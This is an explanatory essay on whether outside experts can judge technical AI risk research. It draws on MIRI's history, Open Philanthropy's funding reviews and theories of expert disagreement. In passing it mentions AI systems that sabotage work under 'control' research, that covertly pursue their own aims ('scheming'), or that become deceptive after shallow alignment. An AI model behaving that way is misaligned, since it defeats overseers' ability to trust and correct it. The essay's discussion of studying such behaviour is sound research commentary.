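# Should outside experts judge technical research on AI risk?

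## What is being judged, and who counts as an outsider

Technical AI risk research is the mathematical, empirical and conceptual study of how advanced AI systems could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Donors who want to fund this research, officials who want to base rules on it and students who want to make a career of it usually cannot check its quality. Most of the people who can check it belong to the field, and many of them joined because they already thought the danger was real. Some people therefore propose that specialists from established disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics, philosophy and economics, should judge it instead. Whether that is a good idea depends on what they would judge and who counts as an outsider.

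### The field and two of its organisations

People disagree about what counts as AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper by philosophers, starts from a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, then gives evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if the field were narrower. This report is concerned with the narrower field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Its entries include "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), "control" (getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

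Much technical research on AI risk now looks like ordinary machine learning. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The count leaves out work that some researchers publish only on web forums.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, was for years the main work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and at first it mostly publicised AI risk. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. According to its *Research* page, its main aim since 2024 has been to persuade policymakers to halt the development of ever more general AI, and alignment research (work on making AI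 systems pursue the goals their makers intend) is now a fairly small part of what it does.

Open Philanthropy is the funder this report discusses most. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has funded AI safety research since 2015. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Despite its money and staff, it found MIRI hard to assess. The institute's priorities were unusual and its papers did not always fit an academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy could find few people who clearly had the right background to evaluate them.

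### Correctness, difficulty and relevance

"Is this research any good?" runs together three questions, and different people are competent to answer them.

Correctness is whether a result is right. Logical induction, for example, is a MIRI result about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The central condition is, very roughly, that no trading strategy can earn unlimited profits at those prices if it risks only a limited amount and a computer can run it in reasonable time. Whether MIRI's algorithm meets this condition is a matter of proof, which a logician or theoretical computer scientist can check without holding any view about AI catastrophe. Statisticians and machine learning researchers can do the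 same for experiments.

Difficulty is how hard the result was to get. Another MIRI paper extends Löb's theorem, a classical result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to proofs of limited length. A sound proof might be an exercise that any specialist could do in an afternoon, or it might have needed a new idea. Logicians are again the people to ask, but they now need to know the literature as well as follow the argument. Their answer helps a funder judge how able the researchers are, but not whether the theorem is useful.

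Relevance is whether the result would reduce risk. Sparse autoencoders are tools meant to split the activity inside a model into parts that a person can read. Arb Research's list of 2025 outputs includes a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results when it tried the tools on practical tasks and then gave them a lower priority. This can happen even when the mathematics is correct. Logical induction has no comparable practical test. The theorem that MIRI's researchers proved still holds, but MIRI now thinks alignment research in general is "extremely unlikely to succeed in time".

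No established discipline covers relevance. Judging it requires a forecast of what future AI systems will be like, a view of how they would go wrong, and a guess about whether a technique will still work on them. Even people in the field find this hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal out of a pair. Before any discussion the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements and the analysis kept only strong preferences, and to 77% on a final set of pairs whose scores were well apart. The scores measured overall merit, not just relevance, and some of the disagreement came from people misreading a proposal. Still, a donor who relies on one insider's first reading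 gets something close to one person's taste. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, it asked outside academics about progress and left relevance to its own advisers.

### Outside the company or outside the field

"Independent" and "outside" have an organisational sense and an intellectual one, and public discussion of AI tends to mix them up.

METR, a non-profit, tests the most advanced AI agents and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Organisationally, it is unusually independent of those developers. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although the companies give it access to their models and a significant amount of free use. Intellectually, however, it is an insider. Its mission statement says that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world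 needs early warning. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, has explained that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, because it has to follow the companies' increasingly intricate safety arguments. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that several METR researchers came from the leading companies, and others from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplies much of the field's money.

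METR is a good body to ask whether a company has understated what its new model can do, because it has the skills and no stake in selling the model. Its "yes" on whether loss of control is a serious prospect at all adds much less to what other insiders have already said, though that doesn't make it wrong. Someone can also be inside the organisation but outside the field, such as an engineer at an AI company who thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense.

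The intellectual sense is the one that matters for judging the research. An *insider* is someone who works in the AI risk research community or shares its main assumptions. An *outside expert* is a recognised specialist in a relevant discipline who is not an insider. By these definitions, METR's staff are insiders, and a professor of logic who has never thought much about AI risk is an outside expert.

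Outsiders have become harder to distinguish from insiders as the field has grown. The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, all eminent academic computer scientists, and dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to the document. A decade ago, a donor might have turned to such people as outside experts. People who help set a field's priorities are no longer outsiders when judging whether those priorities are sound, though they may be excellent outside judges of a particular theorem.

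Disagreeing with the field is also not enough to make someone an outside expert. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in work presented at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), study AI safety as a community with its own forums, forecasts and prize competitions, and think that nobody can properly evaluate its claims without understanding that culture. Silva objects that the community's idea of catastrophe leaves out racial harm. Both are outsiders with relevant knowledge of how the community chooses its problems, but neither line of work has any special authority on whether a proof about logical induction is correct.

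### The novice and the two experts

Suppose an insider calls a line of research vital and a distinguished professor calls it a waste of money. A donor who understands neither the research nor the objection faces what the philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/two-expert problem. Goldman defined a novice as someone who has no opinions in the subject, or none held firmly enough to test the experts against. He asked whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over the other while they remain novices. He thought they sometimes can, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

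**Arguments.** Much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Sometimes the novice cannot even understand it, as with a proof in mathematical logic. Many claims about AI risk are easy to understand but still esoteric. Anyone can understand the claim that a superficial attempt to align a model may produce a deceptive one, but a novice cannot check it and may mistake understanding the claim for being able to judge it.

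A novice can also watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman counts that as some evidence, though inconclusive, that the first has more expertise. He trusts quick and smooth replies much less, because practice can produce them. Insiders in AI risk research have argued these points for years, while a visiting economist may be hearing them for the first time, so the insiders would sound fluent whether or not they were right.

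**Credentials.** Goldman treated a credential as a kind of agreement, because an examiner passes a student who has mastered the methods, and accepts the propositions, that the examiner considers fundamental. The field's own credentials fit this description closely. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, admits applicants at a rate almost as low as Harvard's, and the AI Alignment Forum, a selective website for the field's research, requires new members to earn "significant trust" from existing ones. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Admission to either may well be a sign of talent, but the people who grant it are insiders. A university chair carries a wider discipline's endorsement, but it is for skill at that discipline's problems, which may not be relevant to AI risk.

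**Interests and biases.** Goldman cited a study of published economic analyses of cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. AI risk researchers face similar pressures in both directions. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article, and a researcher who depends on such grants has a reason to find catastrophe plausible. Inside AI companies, the pressure may be the opposite. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar there than claims about its downsides. Outside academics also have an interest, because they compete with the field for students and prestige.

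Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This conflict of interest counts in the article's favour, because some of its criticism is directed at that funder. Goldman worried most about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who asks another expert in the field for a second opinion will encounter the same bias.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If an expert's predictions keep coming true, the expert must know something about the subject.

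The central claims of AI risk research may never be tested like that. If a safety technique goes into use and no catastrophe follows, the novice cannot tell whether the technique worked or the danger was never there. If a catastrophe does follow, the novice finds out too late. Smaller claims can be checked. METR once listed finding new security flaws in software among the things AI systems would probably be able to do oneday, and has since removed it because they now can. This supports the field's forecasts of capability, but it is weak evidence about anybody's ability to make AI safer.

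Failures are just as hard for a novice to judge. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this verdict in its 2024 strategy update. He based it on his and Yudkowsky's loss of hope in the work, which a donor could not have observed independently. Funders have the same trouble in other fields. For aims such as lowering the risk of catastrophic bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving finds formal estimates of cost-effectiveness less informative and relies more on qualitative comparison.

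### How much another favourable review adds

That leaves agreement among experts, which a donor can weigh using a *likelihood ratio*, or how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reviewer would praise a research programme with probability 60% if it would reduce risk and 30% if it would not. The reviewer's praise then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Praise from a reviewer who praises everything has a ratio of 1, so it gives the donor no evidence about whether the programme would reduce risk.

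To update, the donor multiplies the odds by the ratio. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and one favourable review with a ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 4, or 33%. Five independent reviews like this have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32, which raises the original odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all five reviewers are repeating one source, the combined ratio is still 2, and the donor should stop at 33%.

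Goldman showed why with two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. The combined likelihood ratio is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H).

If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the second fraction are then 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when H is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

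*Independence*, accordingly, is the degree to which one reviewer's verdict adds information beyond what the others' verdicts already gave. It does not require reviewers to disagree. Two good reviewers will often agree because both have noticed the truth. It also comes in degrees. Suppose each reviewer after the first adds a factor of only 1.2, because all of them learned the subject from the same few people:

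| Favourable reviews | Combined ratio | Donor's probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a ratio of 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Five, fully independent, 2 each | 32 | 89% |
| Five, partly dependent (2, then 1.2 for each of the others) | 4.1 | 51% |
| Five, all repeating one source | 2 | 33% |
| Five, fully independent, 1.1 each | 1.6 | 29% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is someone who carefully compares several rival authorities and then faithfully follows one, because that choice is itself some evidence about the authority. In Goldman's formula, the second fraction would then be greater than 1. A computer scientist who studied both sides before joining the AI risk field therefore adds some evidence even when repeating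 the field's views, and how much depends on how they made the choice.

Where the field falls between 32 and 2 is an empirical question, and nobody has a precise answer. There are reasons to put it well below 32. Transformer quotes researchers who examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. They found that a small set of overlapping authors from one close-knit community had written most of the papers claiming to find it, so ten such papers are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. On the other side, Goldman allowed that a person can hear an expert's reasons, look hard for flaws the expert missed, find none and only then agree. Such agreement counts as additional evidence, and some insiders have surely reached their views this way.

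Outsiders can also repeat one another's opinions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". If a hundred professors thought so because their departments did, a donor should have given their views the weight of only a handful of independent opinions.

The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to do the judging. Its five reviewers are fully independent, but they understand the question so poorly that each is barely more likely to praise a good programme than a bad one. Together they change the donor's belief less than one competent insider would. A good logician's ratio is probably far above 2 when judging correctness, whatever the logician thinks about AI, but it could be close to 1 when judging relevance.

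## The case for asking outside experts

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) to work out what to tell its donors. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Karnofsky already accepted its most controversial premises, that a badly designed AI could end humanity and that a safe one, if it came first, would do enormous good, but he had doubts about the institute's work. According to his notes, he gave his own intuitions little weight because he knew little about AI research, and looked instead at people who "ought to know better". The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally and thought best placed to judge mostly disagreed with the institute for the same reasons he did.

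### People who ought to know better

The institute replied that it had impressive supporters, including the investor Peter Thiel, who had given $250,000 in the past year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor.

Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements such as patents, publications or products that sell. He did not think the mission required them, but he thought people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to turn some of it into something that strangers would find impressive. The institute said it was trying to publish in academic journals, but it was wary of patents and products because knowledge that helps anyone build a general AI could make the danger worse. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless areas where it could demonstrate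 its ability, and the two sides did not discuss the matter further.

Most of what he asked for would have measured the team's ability. A patent in speech recognition would show that the team was clever, but not that its theory would make AI safer. A funder backing a small team on a problem that may take decades has good reason to care about ability, but outsiders can vouch for it without judging whether the team's work is relevant to AI safety.

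He then raised his doubts with Tallinn, first on a phone call that Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic) joined, and then over six weeks of email. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn, speaking as a lifelong programmer, vouched for the team. He also rejected the demand for by-products, saying that someone searching for a cure for their own terminal illness does not insist that the cure be useful for something else. Most of the emails were about an AI that would work like Google Maps, reporting the best plan without carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI would probably take this form if it arrived suddenly, and that the institute's work would then be irrelevant. Tallinn put the chance of everything going as this scenario required at less than 10%.

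Karnofsky told Tallinn that he could change his mind if he heard a persuasive argument on the substance or saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". By the end, he thought their disagreement had less to do with computer science than with philosophy, such as how to act on small probabilities, and with guesses about how people would use a powerful AI. Tallinn saw little value in that diagnosis, since they had already found one concrete scenario on which they differed. But if Karnofsky was right, his test of expert consensus had a problem, because most of the dispute lay outside computer scientists' expertise.

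He made the complaint again in a long public critique in 2012. The part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* includes the charge "Lack of impressive endorsements". Karnofsky thought that, given how much was at stake if the institute was right, it should have won over more impressive people if it was arguing well. He also questioned whether the supporters he had been pointed to shared its views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the view that general AI will be catastrophic by default. The futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. As far as Karnofsky knew, neither had said on the record that he agreed with the institute's specific views. An eminent person can give money to an organisation or speak at its conference without believing its central claim, so a donor who treats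 such support as a favourable review is mistaken.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, conceded most of this. He agreed that the endorsements were limited and said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get any. But he pointed out that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and discussed the work of people associated with the institute. He did not concede the point about products, which he said would distract from the main work. He also noted that forecasts about events 30 years away cannot provide quick feedback.

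Karnofsky himself later gave the best reply to his argument. He had first guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to engage. Then he got to know AI researchers better, watched how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI; most of the experts whose silence had worried him had not been withholding a refutation.

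Experts' silence about an argument should worry a donor more if more of those experts have read it. In 2011 Karnofsky treated the silence as if it came from people who had read the argument. Suppose an expert who studies the argument carefully would endorse it in public with probability 40% if it is sound and 5% if it is not. One such expert's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Ten independent silences have a combined ratio of about 0.01, which lowers a donor's confidence that the argument is sound from 20% to 0.3%. Now suppose each expert had only a one in ten chance of having studied it. The chances of an endorsement fall to 4% and 0.5%, the ten silences have a combined ratio of about 0.7, and the donor's confidence falls only from 20% to 15%.

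He changed his mind about the risk but not about the institute's research. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to MIRI in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about that research.

### Who stays to hear the whole argument

In his critique, Karnofsky also accused the institute of being too selective about whose feedback it took seriously and of favouring people who shared its preconceptions. A similar bias arises even if nobody behaves badly, because people mostly join the AI risk field after finding the case for the risk convincing. A donor therefore learns little from finding that nearly everyone in the field believes the risk is real. Economists and biologists did not choose their careers by whether they feared AI, so their opinions do not have this bias.

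The essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* explains why the usual objection to asking outside experts, that insiders have studied the arguments and outsiders have not, can be true and still prove little. People who reject the opening argument don't stay for the deeper ones, so the deeper arguments reach only people whom the opening one persuaded. If people picked at random had to hear every argument, most might remain unconvinced.

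The effect is worse when the case is a long chain of plausible but fuzzy steps, because people then drop out at different places. Take an argument with five steps, each of which 80% of those who reach it accept:

| Step | People who hear it | Reject it and leave | Accept it and go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 410 |
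| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |

Two thirds of the original thousand reject the argument, but 80% of the people who have heard all of it believe it. Whichever step a sceptic objected to, the believers can also truthfully say that most people who considered it found it fine. This makes the believers feel very secure, but they would feel the same whether the conclusion was true or false, so their confidence has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence for the conclusion.

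None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Every field selects its members in some way, and we don't distrust number theorists because people who dislike numbers avoid the field. But people can become number theorists without first having an opinion on whether a disputed proof works. Philosophy of religion is a closer parallel to AI risk research. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, points out that most philosophers are atheists, while most philosophers of religion, who spend far more time on the arguments about God, are theists. He discounts the specialists' support for theism because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

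The case for AI risk has had more sustained work than the case against it. Groups such as MIRI have employed people for years to develop it, while much of the opposing case comes from people with other jobs who wrote an article and moved on. Defenders of the field can fairly say that selection effects are everywhere and that the remedy is to read the sceptics, who have argued their side for decades. But the sceptics are selected too, since an academic who finds the topic silly may never write about it and one who finds it infuriating will. Asking outsiders therefore helps most when the funder chooses them without regard to their views and pays them to hear the whole argument, rather than collecting what outsiders have already said in public.

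### Few admirers next door

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, argued in 2017 that outside researchers' lack of interest in agent foundations was evidence against it. Agent foundations, the mathematics of ideal reasoning, was then MIRI's main work. Dewey expected a reasonable number of AI researchers outside MIRI to recognise good basic science of AI when they saw it, even if its style was foreign to them. Few had become strong advocates of agent foundations, so he concluded that it was less likely to be good basic science. He also concluded that it was less likely to apply to AI systems resembling those of the time, because researchers would have found it more interesting if it did.

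Dewey accepted that academics neglected MIRI partly for social reasons, since it stood outside the university system and wrote in an odd way. But MIRI had also proposed other problems, such as how to specify human values to a machine and how to build a machine that lets people correct it, and a few prominent researchers strongly supported those. Stuart Russell had made one of them a central theme of his work. MIRI's reputation was the same in both cases, so it could not fully explain the neglect. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a simple count of admirers.

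Because agent foundations had few advocates and Dewey doubted whether its mathematics would ever fit real systems, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming little other safety research. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. MIRI's own researchers were far more optimistic, and he respected their record enough to think it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Their opinion therefore counted in the work's favor, and a 10% chance was enough for him to want some of it to continue.

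Dewey also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it had gained few advocates among professional philosophers. He kept his high opinion of the work and blamed its limited support on social dynamics and poor communication.

He could treat the two cases differently because he had talked to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory, and his confidence rested mainly on what they told him. He knew of no similar group for agent foundations. This rule is defensible, but it considerably weakens the case for relying on a profession's indifference. If a few careful readers can outweigh that indifference, it was only a substitute for careful reading, and a funder who can pay for the reading should do so.

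Dewey also relied less on outsiders than his argument suggests. He said the assessment by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers was probably his biggest single piece of evidence on this point. The advisers were strong researchers by ordinary academic standards and had, in his words, "genuine understanding of the importance of alignment", which he thought made them among the best-qualified outsiders available. They were outside MIRI, but they shared the field's main assumption, so for the purpose of judging independence they were insiders. MIRI has since moved away from research, but it did so because it lost hope in alignment research generally, so this does not show that Dewey's doubts about agent foundations in particular were right.

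### How neighbours keep a standard

Dewey assumed that researchers can recognise good work in subjects close to their own. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) tried to explain how they do it. He asked how scientific opinion, which decides what journals publish and who gets a post, can exist when no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science.

Polanyi answered that each scientist can judge a somewhat wider area than the one they work in. A specialist's area of competent judgement overlaps with those of specialists in neighbouring fields, whose areas overlap with others in turn. Where two areas overlap, the specialists on both sides have to agree about what counts as good work. These overlapping agreements keep roughly the same standard "all the way from astronomy to medicine", although no astronomer could referee a medical paper. Each scientist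 trusts work in distant fields by relying on a chain of specialists who can each check the next.

He thought funding decisions depended on a shared standard across the sciences. If one branch accepted much weaker papers than another, too much effort would flow into it, and no one could notice without that standard.

Polanyi did not apply this argument to AI risk, but it extends easily. Suppose a field publishes on its own websites, trains its own students and gets its money from donors who share its outlook. If no specialists from neighbouring fields read its work, its standards could fall or drift a long way without anyone inside noticing, however honest and clever they were. A funder comparing its work with other research would be relying on judgments that might reflect different standards. Bringing in a logician or a statistician would restore a link between the field's standards and those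 of its neighbours.

Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken, and that it can then discourage or suppress original work for a time. He thought science had to run this risk to keep out "cranks and dabblers". One of his examples is worrying for anybody with a strange idea. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire seemed to transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. When Polanyi asked physicists about it, they shrugged. They could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

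So experts in neighbouring fields may have judged a claim competently even if none of them writes a refutation, which is how Karnofsky read their silence in 2011. But the physicists could judge Rayleigh's result against well-tested physics, which it contradicted. A computer scientist who dismisses a claim about machines far more capable than today's has no comparable body of knowledge to judge it against.

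A bigger gap in the argument is that Polanyi's standard, scientific merit, leaves out usefulness. He broke merit down into plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject) and originality. His network of neighbours could therefore judge a theorem about ideal reasoning deep and original without settling whether it makes a catastrophe any less likely. Polanyi thought the aim of steering science towards public benefit was "impossible and indeed nonsensical", but a donor who funds AI risk research is trying to do that.

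### The charge of insularity

AI risk research is closely related to logic, decision theory, statistics, and above all ordinary machine learning. Recent critics complain that its researchers don't talk enough to people in those fields.

Interpretability is the clearest case, because an established discipline already existed. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, complain that newcomers who study the insides of language models ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor, listed the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they did not know how to write a machine learning paper. A reviewer from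 the older discipline could spot a reinvented method in an afternoon and save the researchers time, without having any opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

Other critics think the field repeats mistakes as well as methods. In 2025, researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They argued that confirmation bias and insularity spoiled that well-meant research, and that safety researchers who sincerely worry about rogue AI may over-interpret a model's behaviour in the same way. These critics take the risk seriously and want stricter evidence for it. If they are right, a specialist in animal behaviour might judge a scheming experiment better than another AI researcher.

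Another complaint is that the field asks the wrong outsiders. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their subject, draws its respondents from people who have published at certain conferences. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the group left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics even after it expanded its list.

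Open Philanthropy's own commissions support the charge only in part. For a 2021 report on whether cultured meat could replace much of the world's meat, it hired David Humbird, a chemical engineer with long experience of costing industrial processes. Its 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive came from one of its own analysts, Ajeya Cotra, whose degree was a bachelor's in electrical engineering and computer science. Two AI researchers advised her, one of them Dario Amodei. But while people train to cost factories, no profession trains people to forecast transformative AI, though machine learning, neuroscience and economics all bear on the question.

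Insiders mostly defend their habits on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years anywhere else. Peer review in computer science also works poorly. So many overworked referees have ChatGPT do their reviews that a major conference, ICML, has expanded its ethics statement to condemn the practice. These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but weaker reasons not to pay two competent strangers to read a paper in a week.

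The charge is also stronger against research that appears only on the field's own forums. Silva's count of conference papers shows that much of the field's work now goes through the same referees as other machine learning research.

### Deferring to the better clock

Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks when he wrote his essay, goes further than any of these critics. He argues that on almost any question, you should base your beliefs on the views of people at least as well placed to judge as you are, and give your own opinion no more weight than any one of theirs.

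Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They look at the same tree and share all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because nothing favours either of them. Over thousands of trees, splitting the difference will be more accurate than always siding with either one. Lewis says that if this is the best policy for the bystander, it is the best policy for Adam too. The gain grows with more people. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of ten people's guesses is about three times as accurate as one person's guess, and the average of a hundred is about ten times as accurate.

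He thinks laypeople should defer almost completely to experts, because the two are not equally reliable. Someone with a sundial would not average its reading with that of an atomic clock. On any question, he thinks a layperson should identify the group most likely to be expert in it, believe them if they agree, and not be confident in any answer if they are split.

People who resist asking outside experts usually say that the experts are biased or have overlooked something. Lewis answers the charge of bias by asking "How are you better?" Academic economists may well have ideological blind spots, but so do amateur economists, who also know less economics. He suggests that anyone who thinks the experts have missed an argument should show it to them. If it is as strong as it seems, some of them will change their minds. He also describes a bet in which a believer and a sceptic hire an expert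 to read the argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves significantly towards the argument, and the believer pays if not. Funders of AI risk research could run this test cheaply and often.

Lewis thought that effective altruists and the closely related "rationalist" community badly needed such tests. Work that looked groundbreaking to them, he wrote, tended to strike specialists as "misguided or rudimentary". They could explain away any single specialist's verdict, but if specialists in many fields say the same, they should wonder whether the fault is their own. He also thought that these communities, despite their talk of independent thinking, deferred heavily to a few of their own leaders, so their internal agreement was even weaker evidence than it seemed.

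This is suggestive evidence at best. Lewis declined to name specific work, and the topics he listed as the worst offenders, including free will, macroeconomics and population ethics, do not include AI risk. Those topics each have a large community of experts, so other work on them can be rudimentary by comparison. He accepted that there is hardly anyone to defer to on a few questions, including his own estimate of how much healthy life a doctor saves over a career. He checked that estimate against more distant experts, and he suggested imagining whether a crowd of reasonable people would agree.

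His rule also goes wrong if reviewers apply it before they report their views. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice first moves halfway toward Adam's view and reports 60%, the average of the three reports rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. Lewis's remedy is for people to report their own judgment, before adjusting for anyone else's, and to defer only in private. A funder should therefore collect outside reviews before the reviewers talk to one another.

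The hardest problem for his approach is choosing the experts. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would soon build an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, Lewis thinks specialists in explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To defer to the right experts, the person asking had to know already that the question was about physics, and knowing that is a good part of understanding the answer. Whether people could lose control of a very capable AI might be a question for machine learning engineers, economists, or some group that does not exist yet.

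Lewis suggests watching who changes their mind when the rival groups talk to each other. If the physicists convinced some of the explosives specialists, and the specialists convinced none of the physicists, an onlooker could tell whom to believe without learning the physics. Between 2011 and 2016, Karnofsky moved closer to the AI risk field's view of the danger, but not to its view of MIRI's mathematics. An onlooker has to notice such people while they are changing their minds, because an outsider who comes to share the field's main assumptions becomes an insider.

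## The case that outside experts cannot judge the field

Many insiders welcome outside review in principle but doubt that anyone would learn much from it. Some of their reasons appeared in the comments on a blog post about charity, *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* (Hurford, 2013), which argued that donors who are very unsure about a cause should spend money on finding out more, for instance by asking relevant experts to review it. When a reader asked how to become more certain about MIRI, one reply suggested such a review. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, agreed, but he wanted reviewers who had shown that they could change their minds and who would work through the arguments with MIRI's staff. A commenter objected that this sounded like an excuse prepared in advance, because if the results were bad, MIRI could say it had picked the wrong experts.

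### One review, two audiences

Muehlhauser answered that MIRI wants to learn from a review whether its basic assumptions are sound, while outsiders want to learn whether MIRI deserves their support. He thought the two groups should react differently to the same review because they know very different amounts about AI risk.

One of Muehlhauser's examples was Russ Roberts, an economist and podcast host who had been worried about AI. Roberts was apparently relieved when Kevin Kelly, a well-known technology writer, explained why he wasn't worried. Kelly's explanation drew on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that an idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Muehlhauser thought this was irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, so he learned almost nothing from Kelly's verdict. Roberts could not tell that it was irrelevant. He knew only that Kelly was calm, that the economist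 Robin Hanson thought people should worry, and that both had fairly good credentials for long-range forecasting.

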